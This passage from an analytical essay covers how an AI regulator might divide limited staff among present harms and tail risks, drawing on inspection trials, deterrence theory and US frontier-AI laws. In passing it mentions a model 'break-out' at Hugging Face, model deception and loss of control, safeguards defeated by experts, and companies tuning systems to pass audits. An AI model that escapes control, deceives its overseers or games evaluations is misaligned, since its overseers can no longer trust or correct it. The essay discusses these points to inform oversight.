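Future victims also have claims to protection, even though they cannot complain about an injury that has not happened. Most of the people whom an epidemic would kill in 2030 are alive now. A supporter of floors can answer that a certain injury gives someone a stronger claim than a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same injury. That seems right when one person's claim competes with another's, but if regulators applied it everywhere, almost nobody would have a strong claim to protection from rare disasters. Few people would accept that for dams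 or nuclear reactors. The argument from claims therefore supports a floor for tail risks as well.

A floor is a minimum number of staff kept on a harm. Victims' claim to protection can justify one when a calculation would remove all the staff, especially if the calculation rests on disputed probabilities. The claim does not determine how many staff the floor should include, and it does not support equal shares. It also cannot justify staff who protect nobody, such as a team too small to finish an investigation or one whose job the police or another authority already does. Complaint work that the law requires counts towards the floor. If every group with a claim received a generous floor, the floors could use up the whole budget, and the regulator would have to choose between claims again. Staff assigned to meet a floor could also sometimes prevent more harm elsewhere.

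### Whether present harms and tail risks compete

Reserving a minimum number of staff for present harms matters most if tail risks would otherwise draw them away, and people disagree about whether that happens. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to it. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) reports that some critics go further and call talk of extinction a trick by technology companies to distract from the harms of their products.

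The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into causal steps. In one version, the talk increases hype and investment in AI, which draw effort away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, that need not have led regulators to neglect present harms. In another version, the talk gives prominence to technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation. Such executives could well distract from present harms, but they might have been just as prominent without any talk of extinction.

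Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that the same oversight can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. For example, red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal both toxic replies and how much dangerous information the model contains. They add that fear of catastrophe can bring political support and money to regulation that also covers discrimination and privacy. Arnold and Toner list other shared measures, including expert public staff, better ways to measure AI, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, and clear liability. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from present AI could make other existential risks worse. It proposes mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they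 are.

These are good arguments for passing laws that cover both kinds of harm, but they are less help to a regulator with a fixed staff. Testers can use the same access to a model to look for toxic replies and for biological knowledge, but they need different experts to judge the answers. Tokson and colleagues accept that many particular uses of AI need their own rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator has ten staff-years and spends four on shared work, such as an incident database. It must still divide the other six between present harms and tail risks.

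The best experimental evidence on distraction concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

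Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capacity to cause immediate risks also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third.

One result in the second experiment pointed the other way: people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, and found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be chance. Across all groups in that experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

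*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, treats this as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments are evidence against the claim that a few headlines about extinction make readers care less about bias or job losses. However, a participant can rate both harms higher, while a regulator with 36 staff cannot assign more of them to both. The experiments also measured opinions after a single set of headlines, and years of lobbying and news could affect budgets differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can push documented harms out of view.

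Public concern can still move staff over time. In the 1980s, the EPA's effort matched the public's worries more closely than it matched the rankings of the agency's own experts. The AI Act's timetable is not clear evidence of distraction. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models before the hiring rules applied, but the legislators who postponed those rules blamed the delay on missing standards and authorities, and they banned sexual deepfakes in the same amendment. A more direct test would compare the staff-years that regulators spent on each harm before and after 2023, when extinction became a mainstream political topic.

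## Estimating how much harm an hour of work prevents

After assigning the staff that law and fairness require, a regulator can send the rest wherever they prevent the most harm, which may not be where the harm is largest. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals abroad use freely downloadable AI models for scams that cost a country €400 million a year. The regulator cannot reach the criminals or recall the models, and ten inspectors working for a year reduce the losses by only €100,000. At 1,500 hours per staff-year, that is about €7 for each hour of work. An airline's chatbot, by contrast, gives customers the wrong refund rules and costs them €3 million a year. One inspector gets the airline to correct it in 100 hours. In the first year alone, that prevents €30,000 of losses for each hour of work.

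After those 100 hours, more work on the airline would prevent no further harm, so the regulator needs a new estimate for the inspector's next task. Nobody can directly observe how much harm an extra hour prevents, because they would have to know what the same company would have done without the inspector. The best estimates come from regulators that chose some of their targets by lottery.

### The lottery for American workplace inspections

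The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. Comparing those workplaces with the rest would suggest that inspections cause injuries, because inspectors go to dangerous places. Comparing each workplace before and after a visit tends to overstate the benefit of inspections. A factory that OSHA picks after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without an inspection.

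From 1999 to 2014 OSHA ran a programme that avoided both problems, although the agency had not designed it for research. Each year OSHA surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces and listed the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates, plus about 7,000 with the next highest. Most of its 81 local offices could not inspect every workplace on their lists, so an office entered the number it could manage and OSHA's software picked that many at random. Inspectors arrived unannounced, walked through the site looking for hazards, discussed their findings with the managers and usually fined the company for violations.

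*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared the workplaces that the lottery picked with those it passed over. The sample had 16,141 cases, each one workplace on one year's list between 2001 and 2010. Because the lottery picked at random, a later difference in injuries between the two groups was probably due to the inspections. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep a worker off work for days) over five years, a fall of 9%.

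Johnson and colleagues report in their appendix that, by the end of the fourth year after the lottery, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces it had picked and 28% of the others. A plain comparison of the groups therefore understates the effect of an inspection, and the size of the effect depends on how researchers correct for this. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance. That analysis covered four years instead of five and did not adjust for inspections in the comparison group. In it, each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries, a 4% reduction, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

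Inspections look like a good return even if the smaller estimate of injuries averted is right. Johnson and colleagues put the cost of a serious injury to workers, employers and the rest of society at $53,529, and Arnold Ventures puts the cost of an inspection to OSHA at $3,400. If an inspection averted 2.4 injuries, it was worth roughly $125,000, about 35 times its cost. If it averted 0.8, it was worth about $43,000, nearly 13 times its cost. Neither ratio counts what employers spent to make their workplaces safer.

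Employers reported these injuries themselves, so some of the drop could be due to less reporting. An earlier trial in California suggests that most of it was real. The state required its inspectors to choose some workplaces at random, and the researchers measured injuries from workers' compensation claims, which do not depend on the records OSHA requires, according to the trade magazine ISHN's *Study*. Injuries fell by 9.4%.

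### Better targets for the same number of inspections

Johnson and colleagues also used the lottery to estimate what OSHA would have achieved with different targets. They trained two machine-learning models on a random half of their sample, one to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection and the other to predict how many an inspection would prevent. They then applied both models to the other half, where they could compare the predictions with what had happened, and repeated the exercise with 250 different splits.

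OSHA had ranked workplaces for inspection by their injury rate from two years earlier. According to a study quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), it could have averted 1.9 times as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces with the most injuries over several past years. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many, and choosing those with the largest predicted reduction in injuries would have averted 2.2 times as many. The gain over the decade would have been worth up to $850 million. A simple average of past records would have captured about three-quarters of that gain, and a regulator can explain an average to a company more easily than a machine-learning model.

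Targeting the highest expected injuries thus did nearly as well as targeting the highest expected reduction, probably because an OSHA inspection removes a broadly similar share of injuries at most of these workplaces and so prevents more where there are more to prevent. Knittel and Stolper (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, found something similar in a programme that urged American households to save electricity, where a household's earlier consumption was one of the two strongest predictors of how much it would save.

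This helps a regulator with little data, because predicting harm takes only records of past harm, while predicting the effect of an inspection takes a trial. But targeting by predicted harm worked for one kind of harm and one tool, among workplaces that OSHA had already listed as dangerous. It doesn't work for choosing between the foreign scams and the airline's chatbot, because the regulator can remove almost none of the harm from the scams and nearly all of the harm from the chatbot. Within a single kind of harm, such as biased hiring programs, a regulator can reasonably start with the programs that probably do the most damage.

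The gain per hour may be smaller than the gain per inspection. OSHA had ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the models predicted the number of injuries, which tends to be higher at large sites. Large sites probably take longer to inspect.

Better targeting also depends on honest records. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, Adam Finkel, a former OSHA official, warned that injury rates lead inspectors to many firms that obey the rules and away from dangerous firms that under-report injuries. Another regulator's records helped identify dangerous sites, as OSHA's inspectors found conditions more than five times as severe at sites that often broke environmental rules as at sites the EPA had never inspected. An AI regulator could likewise check which companies have broken data protection or consumer law.

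### Extra inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of what happens when a regulator has to pick plants for extra inspections at random. The researchers worked with the pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as its rules required. The trial covered 960 industrial plants and paid for enough inspections to bring a random half of them up to the required minimum. Each plant in this half was certain to be visited in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another visit in each later quarter, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from these plants.

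The trial more than doubled the number of inspections but improved compliance only slightly. In the comparison group, about 61% of pollution readings were within the legal limit, and the extra inspections raised that share by about 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers thought the extra visits had gone to the wrong plants, because those visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than the ones the board chose itself. When the board chose, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

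To estimate the effect of this judgment, Duflo and colleagues built a model of the board's choices and fitted it to the trial results. In the model, inspections that the board assigned cut pollution about three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate depends on the assumption that the board was trying to reduce pollution as much as it could.

The board knew some things that were not in its files. After the trial, the researchers measured pollution themselves without telling the board the results. Over the next year, the board paid more visits to the dirtier plants in the comparison group, even after the researchers adjusted for the board's own recent readings. Duflo and colleagues report in their supplement that plants at five or more times the limit received about 0.7 more visits than plants within it; the average was 1.4 visits. Inspectors may have learned about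 these plants from neighbours or colleagues.

The board's information was still poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Better monitoring would also change how widely a regulator should spread its visits. In their simulations, a regulator that could observe only 15% of the variation in pollution did best by concentrating on the few plants that looked worst, because only extreme signals were reliable. A regulator that could observe 60% did best by spreading its visits more widely, because it could also trust moderate signals and reach plants that were cheap to clean up.

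The board also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their pollution limits. The letters had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. They cost almost nothing to send, but a regulator that counted them as work done would overstate what it had achieved.

In both countries, the benefit of an extra inspection depended heavily on which site received it. OSHA's lottery worked well because every workplace in the draw had a bad record, whereas Gujarat's sent inspectors to many plants that had little to correct.

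### Measuring returns on AI oversight

Such trials hardly exist for AI, and a regulator that wants to run one must first decide what to measure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which grades AI laws, marks a law down on measurability if it sets no quantifiable objectives. A regulator whose law sets none can choose an objective that its own staff can test. For hiring programs, this might be the number of qualified applicants per thousand whom a program wrongly rejects, which inspectors can estimate by submitting made-up applications.

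Counting violations would be easier than estimating prevented harm, but the count depends on the inspectors. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's agency reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach, while state auditors found 17 in the same group. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Counting violations also encourages regulators to pursue easy cases. America's tax authority often audits poor people who claim a tax credit because their errors are easy to prove, although auditing the rich could bring in more money, according to Conversable Economist.

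Once the regulator has chosen an objective, it can assign some inspections at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 companies sell hiring programs that look equally risky, and that the regulator can inspect 20 of them in a year at 150 hours each. It picks the 20 at random and tests all 60 programs before and after. At the start, every program wrongly rejects 30 of each 1,000 applicants. A year later, the inspected programs wrongly reject 18 and the others 24. The rate fell by 12 in the inspected programs and by 6 in the others, so the inspections account for only the difference of 6. If each program handles 10,000 applicants a year, the regulator has prevented 1,200 wrongful rejections in 3,000 hours, which is 0.4 per hour, or 600 per staff-year of 1,500 hours.

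The regulator loses little by using this lottery, because it had no reason to prefer any of the 60 companies. If some looked much worse than others, it should inspect those anyway and draw lots among the rest. The comparison with uninspected companies matters more for AI than for factories, since developers often replace their models for reasons unrelated to inspections. The comparison may still understate the effect of inspections if uninspected companies improve because they fear being next.

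A sample of sixty companies can reveal only large effects. OSHA's lottery covered thousands of workplaces, and the result of its preplanned analysis was still not statistically significant. National authorities in the EU could pool their results over several years if they all used the same test.

If a regulator can't assign inspections by lottery, it can use a cutoff to estimate their effect. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces whose injury rates were just above OSHA's threshold for its main inspection list with similar ones just below it. Near the threshold, an inspection lowered the rate of injuries that led to absence or changed duties by 20%, but only in the following year. An AI regulator that inspects every company with more than, say, 50 complaints could compare companies with 51 to 55 complaints and companies with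 45 to 50. As with OSHA, the result would apply only to companies near the cutoff.

Neither method suits the few companies that make the most capable models. But the regulator can at least randomize the order in which it audits each model's safeguards, and compare those it has audited with those still waiting.

Until such results arrive, the regulator has to ask its staff. Before talking to colleagues, each official can write down low, middle and high guesses of the harm that one more staff-year on a task would prevent, and of the harm that losing one would allow. Suppose the guesses for auditing companies that sell hiring programs run from 300 to 900 wrongful rejections prevented per staff-year, and those for checking individual employers from 20 to 150. The ranges do not overlap, so the regulator can move staff to auditing the sellers without a trial. If the guesses for employers ran from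 100 to 700, a trial would be worth running. Officials may exaggerate the value of their own team's work, so they should also make guesses about other teams. When a trial gives a result, the regulator can see whose guesses were close and trust them more next time. The Gujarat evidence supports asking inspectors where to look, but gives less reason to trust their estimates of how much a visit achieves.

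The easiest step is to record what each audit changed. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of audits by journalists, law firms, campaigners and others, lists results such as reforms, lawsuits, regulatory action and the forced disclosure of secret contracts. These are changes in what companies and authorities do, but a regulator's log should also show whether the harm fell. For each audit, it should record the hours spent, the faults found, what the company changed and the result of a second test some months later. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the New York auditors found incomplete documentation as well as missed breaches. Without complete records, a regulator cannot work out later what the hours achieved.

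The regulator should run the second test itself or pay for it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a companion trial in Gujarat in which auditors chosen and paid by the plants tended to misreport emissions. Independent auditors reported more accurately, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

### Returns on tail-risk work

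The injuries OSHA prevented can't be observed directly, so the researchers inferred them by finding that one large group of workplaces had fewer injuries than another. They could detect this difference because injuries are common. AI has never caused a catastrophe, and if it did, the catastrophe would probably strike everyone, including the people the regulator's work was meant to protect, leaving no comparison group.

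Waiting for data would not help regulators estimate the effect of work on rare catastrophes. Suppose a team halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The chance of a decade without one rises from about 99.0% to 99.5%. Such a decade is almost as likely without the team as with it, so it provides very little evidence about the team's effect. Yet if the catastrophe would kill a million people, the team prevents 500 expected deaths a year.

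A regulator can measure the steps that lead to a catastrophe. For an AI model to help someone release a pathogen, that person has to ask for help, the model has to give it despite its safeguards, and the rest of the plan has to succeed. The chance of disaster is the product of the chances of these steps. If inspectors halve the chance that the safeguards fail, they halve the chance of disaster, whatever the other two chances are, provided that the person cannot use another model instead.

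A regulator can use several measures of this kind. Before and after an audit, its testers can count how many dangerous requests get past a model's safeguards and how many hours an expert needs to defeat them. It can agree with a company to plant faults in a system and see what share the company's own monitoring catches. It can time how long companies take to report break-outs like the one at Hugging Face. For loss of control, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for how far AI systems are taking over AI research and how this affects human oversight. It proposes roles for companies, governments and independent researchers in collecting them.

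All these measures can improve even if the danger does not fall. A company may tune its safeguards to the regulator's test questions, so testers need new questions each time. Reported incidents may rise because companies have become more honest, or fall because they have become less honest. The planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones.

Intermediate measures also show the proportion by which a risk falls instead of the amount of harm prevented. Halving the chance of catastrophe prevents far more expected harm if the worried forecasters are right than if the sceptical ones are, and the test results would be the same in both cases. These measures can help a regulator choose between two ways of making safeguards harder to defeat, but not decide how many staff to move from fraud to biological weapons.

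## Choosing between rules, audits and enforcement cases

Most of the evidence on what an hour of a regulator's work achieves comes from inspections, but regulators can also spend staff time writing rules or bringing cases.

### How the tools differ

| | Rule | Audit | Enforcement case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Every firm it covers | One firm, and others that fear being next | One firm, and others that hear of it |
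| Delay | Years | Weeks or months | Often years, with appeals |
| Cost to the regulator | High at first, then the cost of checking | Modest, but repeated for every firm | High and hard to predict |
| Information gained | Little, unless firms must report | Detailed facts about one firm's current conduct | Detailed facts about one past violation |
| Reversibility | Low, because changing it takes a new procedure | High, because staff can move to other work | Low once the case is open |

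The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its requirements for hiring programs will apply from December 2027, more than six years later. Once a rule applies, though, it can take little of the regulator's time per firm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule on hiring programs takes 12 staff-years to write, and that auditing all 60 companies that sell such programs, at 150 hours each, takes 6 staff-years every year. If the companies obeyed the rule without any checks, it would take less staff time than the audits after two years. Few rules work that well, so the regulator has to do some audits too. But an audit achieves little if no rule obliges the company to correct what the inspectors find.

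Enforcement cases suit harms that are already frequent, because punishing a firm for past harm also protects people it might otherwise harm later. If the regulator has picked the wrong firms, it will learn this fairly soon from the number of victims. When many firms make the same mistake, such as selling chatbots to children without an age check, one rule is better than dozens of cases.

For tail risks, punishment after the event comes too late. A regulator does better to require safeguards before a company releases a model and to audit whether they work. It can still bring cases over missing safeguards or false safety reports, without waiting for a disaster. Rulemaking is slow and developers release new models every few months, so a detailed rule may prescribe a test that is obsolete by the time the rule takes effect. Audits are easier to change, and the regulator can use what it learns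 from them to write later rules.

### When breaking a rule pays

In the simplest theory of deterrence, a company compares its gain from breaking a rule with the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose a company saves €200,000 by skipping bias tests on its hiring program. If the regulator has a 5% chance of catching it and the fine is €1 million, the expected penalty is €50,000, so breaking the rule is profitable. To deter the company, the regulator must raise the chance above 20% or the fine above €4 million.

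Inspections take staff and raising fines takes almost none, so the theory seems to favor rare inspections and very large fines, as the economist Gary Becker noted in 1968. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) names several practical limits on fines: politicians may protect important companies, bankruptcy caps what a company can lose, and a rich company can make a case too expensive for a poorer government to pursue. Responsibility inside a large company is also so spread out that prosecutors struggle to find a person to hold accountable.

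The kind of inspection also matters. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* compares effort aimed at a single offence with effort that can uncover many, such as a police patrol. If all effort is specific, the best policy under a wide range of assumptions is an extreme penalty for every offence. If all effort is general, penalties should be low for minor offences and rise with the harm. An inspector who examines a whole chatbot may notice weak protection of children, misleading sales talk and poor security in one visit. If visits are frequent enough to deter the worst of these, small fines will be enough to deter the minor ones.

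A case warns other firms only if they hear about it. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 233 American firms about severe penalties imposed in their own industries for breaking environmental law. Only 42% could identify the prominent case chosen for the survey, but 89% could name some enforcement action against another firm. A steady run of cases may therefore warn an industry better than one famous case.

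Deterrence fails most clearly for catastrophes. Suppose a company's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing €1 trillion of damage, an expected loss to society of €100 million a year. The company is worth €10 billion and cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only €1 million a year, even if courts are certain to make it pay everything it has. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about €1 million a year on prevention, although society would gain from far more. Larger fines after the event would not change this, because the company could not pay them.

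### Harrington's lenient and strict groups

The simple theory also fails to explain ordinary compliance. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, notes that inspections are rare and fines small, yet most observers consider compliance high. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in which the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record. It inspects the lenient group rarely and fines it lightly, and inspects the strict group often and fines it heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm found obeying them in the strict group has a chance of returning.

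Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In each period, firms in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while firms in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A firm in the strict group that broke the rules paid 150 on average, but obeying them cost 200, so the simple theory predicts that it will not obey.

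That prediction leaves out the benefit of obeying, which is a chance to return to the lenient group. A firm that keeps breaking the rules stays in the strict group and pays 150 per period indefinitely. Suppose instead that it obeys while it is there, and that a clean inspection gives it a 90% chance of release. It then has a 45% chance of leaving in each period and stays for about 2.2 periods on average. Back in the lenient group, it breaks the rules again at an average cost of 10 per period until an inspector catches it, which takes about five periods on average. Over the whole cycle it pays about 69 per period, less than half of 150. Economists call this effect enforcement leverage. It depends on a high enough chance of release. If a clean inspection gave only a 10% chance, the cycle would cost about 162 per period, and the firm would do better never to obey.

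The firm in this example obeys less than a third of the time. Friesen notes that sorting firms into groups doesn't help a regulator that wants full compliance, because a firm that always obeys never faces the threat of the strict group. Harrington's scheme therefore suits numerous, fairly small harms, such as misleading chatbots, where partial compliance is much better than none. It is a poor way to enforce safeguards against biological weapons, because a single lapse could be disastrous.

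People respond to the scheme less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 American students play firms for money. With the figures above, the model predicts no compliance in the lenient group and full compliance in the strict one, but the actual rates were 11% and 63%. Compliance did fall, as predicted, when obeying cost more and when release was less likely. Field evidence is thinner. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American paper mills, which found that inspectors visited a mill more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation. They also cite a study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, where inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

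Harrington also assumed that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond 1999) shows that Harrington's results may not hold without those assumptions. An AI regulator will seldom know whether firms are alike or what compliance costs them. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation for high compliance, in which a regulator tolerates some violations in return for better conduct elsewhere.

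A regulator that copies the scheme should let firms out of the strict group even after repeated offences. Adding a third, permanent group for repeat offenders can reduce violations further, but only if inspectors never make mistakes. If they sometimes wrongly fault a firm, every firm eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator is back to inspecting everyone. Bias tests on hiring programs routinely produce such errors.

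### Escalating penalties for American air pollution

The EPA treats air polluters much as Harrington described. It labels serious and repeat offenders "high priority violators", then inspects and fines them more. In a 2019 draft of their paper on this system, Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery where a wrongly closed valve caused a benzene leak in 2011. The refinery received the label, and its fine for a smaller release the next year was double what it would otherwise have been. Regulators removed the label in 2013, after the refinery had invested twice in pollution control, including new monitoring equipment.

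The published version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer's *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), estimates that damage from pollution would rise by 164% if regulators stopped escalating but collected the same total in fines. It also estimates that holding the damage constant without escalating would require 519% more in fines.

These figures come from a model of how plants decide whether to invest, because no American regulator has tried the alternative. The data are unusually good, covering almost every industrial plant in the most polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. The draft estimated that the label alone was as costly to an average plant as a fine of $10,900 every quarter, perhaps because it damaged the plant's relations with its neighbours. It also found that escalating more steeply than the EPA did would achieve little more.

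An AI regulator needs few extra staff to treat repeat offenders more strictly, but it does need a shared record of past violations. If Ireland's 15 authorities kept separate files, a company that broke the rules on hiring programs and later the rules on credit scoring could be treated as a first offender both times.

### Why audits cannot simply follow harm

If regulators audit each kind of harm in proportion to its size, companies learn where inspectors look and can neglect the rest.

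*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that divides its safety work among several harms after learning how an auditor will divide its attention. The auditor sees only statistics that have been blurred to protect individuals' privacy, and must choose which to see more clearly and which to follow up. In one example, three harms would each have a size of 1 if the developer did nothing, and society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others. With equal attention, the developer reduces each harm to about 0.84. When the auditor concentrates on the first harm, the developer reduces it to 0.69 but lets the other two rise to 0.95. Weighted by importance, total harm falls from 4.19 to 3.97. Without the weights, it rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59, so the gain depends on having the weights right.

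Burnat and Davidson also prove that auditing in proportion to harm is not always best. Their counterexample has two equally large and equally important harms, one of which is harder to see through the blurring. A proportional auditor treats them alike, but it would do better, by their measure of poorly observed harm, to shift some precision to the harder one. The proof doesn't show how common such exceptions are. They acknowledge that it is untested whether real developers study an auditor's plans and respond this way.

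What a company would gain by cheating is a better guide to auditing than harm alone. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who may lie to obtain benefits or loans, and calculates audit rates from the payoff and penalty for each possible lie. The same reasoning applies to companies that declare their own AI systems exempt from strict rules. In an invented example, one kind of false declaration saves a company €100,000 and another saves €40,000. The penalty for either is €500,000, and both do equal harm. The regulator receives 100 declarations of each kind and can audit 30 in total.

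If the regulator audits in proportion to harm, it checks 15 of each kind. The expected penalty is then €75,000 for either lie, so only the first is profitable, and dishonest companies will choose it. If the regulator uses the same 30 audits to check 21 of the first kind and 9 of the second, the expected penalties are €105,000 and €45,000, and neither lie is profitable. Under the assumptions of Das and colleagues, a regulator gains nothing by waiting to see the declarations before it sets its audit rates. It can therefore publish the rates in advance, as long as it keeps the names of the chosen companies secret.

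### Why some audits should be random

If a regulator always audits the firms with the most complaints, the others know they are safe. Suppose it oversees 100 firms and can audit 20. If it picks the 16 that look worst and chooses the other 4 at random, each of the remaining 84 firms has an almost 5% chance of being audited. With a penalty of €500,000, that chance deters violations that save less than about €24,000. It will not deter a firm that saves €100,000, but random audits may also find offenders nobody has complained about. Random audits of clean firms are wasteful, as the trial in Gujarat showed, which is a reason to keep the share of random audits small.

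Randomness helps within an audit too, because a company can change its system afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair a system can become without contradicting a limited audit. Suppose a hiring program has judged 500 men and 500 women and accepted half of each. An auditor checks 100 of the decisions and certifies the program as fair. The company then installs a new program that gives the same answers in those 100 cases but accepts all the remaining men and rejects all the remaining women. Whichever cases the auditor chose, the gap between the acceptance rates can reach 80 percentage points. Checking 400 decisions still allows a gap of 20 points.

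This is the worst case, in which a company knows which decisions the auditor checked and can build a program with any pattern of answers. Verma and colleagues cite a proof that, for sufficiently flexible programs, no way of choosing test cases from outside beats picking them at random. Ordinary programs gave less room for manipulation in their own experiments, and choosing the cases that were hardest for the program to decide left less room than random choice did. An auditor can mix random and hard cases, and should come back unannounced with new ones.

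### Getting others to do some of the checking

Three American states have passed laws that make developers of the most capable models do part of the regulator's work. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, California passed SB 53 in September 2025 and New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the only one of the three laws that requires independent audits.

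The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits, starting in 2028, of developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Each developer hires and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The state saves the cost of the audits, but it normally receives only a redacted report, and the developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes.

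The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety plan and the law's other disclosure requirements, not whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer can therefore pass more easily by promising less, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) warns that several developers' plans contain phrases too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" seek outside advice. New York's bill originally contained an audit requirement, but legislators removed it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Trade groups opposed Illinois's requirement because certified auditors and agreed methods do not yet exist. The NYU centre replies that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop them.

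An auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, as the plants' auditors in Gujarat were, even if this year's fee is fixed. Paying auditors for each violation they find also works poorly, according to *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023). The paper simulates a market in which 50 private regulators oversee 50 AI companies, and the companies see how thorough the regulators are before deciding how safe to be. Companies that face a thorough regulator behave safely, so that regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and has no reason to stay thorough. Paying regulators unless they missed unsafe conduct that they should have caught worked better in the simulation. Someone has to discover what they missed, so the government still needs staff who can repeat some of the audits.

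Illinois's fines are small for companies of this size. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's 3% limit would allow a fine of $15 million. Tripling the maximum for later violations is a mild form of the escalation that the EPA uses.

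All three states also require developers to report serious incidents. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours under laws that take effect in January 2027. Reports require little of the regulator and can reveal problems that no inspector would find, but the developer decides whether an event counts. The Illinois definition is narrow. Theft or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic damage. Deception by a model counts without injury, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The break-out at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so a similar event would probably go unreported. The other two laws are unlikely to fill the gap, because Illinois closely follows their definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

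A regulator that wants warning of tail risks needs reports of near misses, in which safeguards failed but nobody was hurt. The Illinois law partly meets this need by requiring large developers to summarize for the state their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

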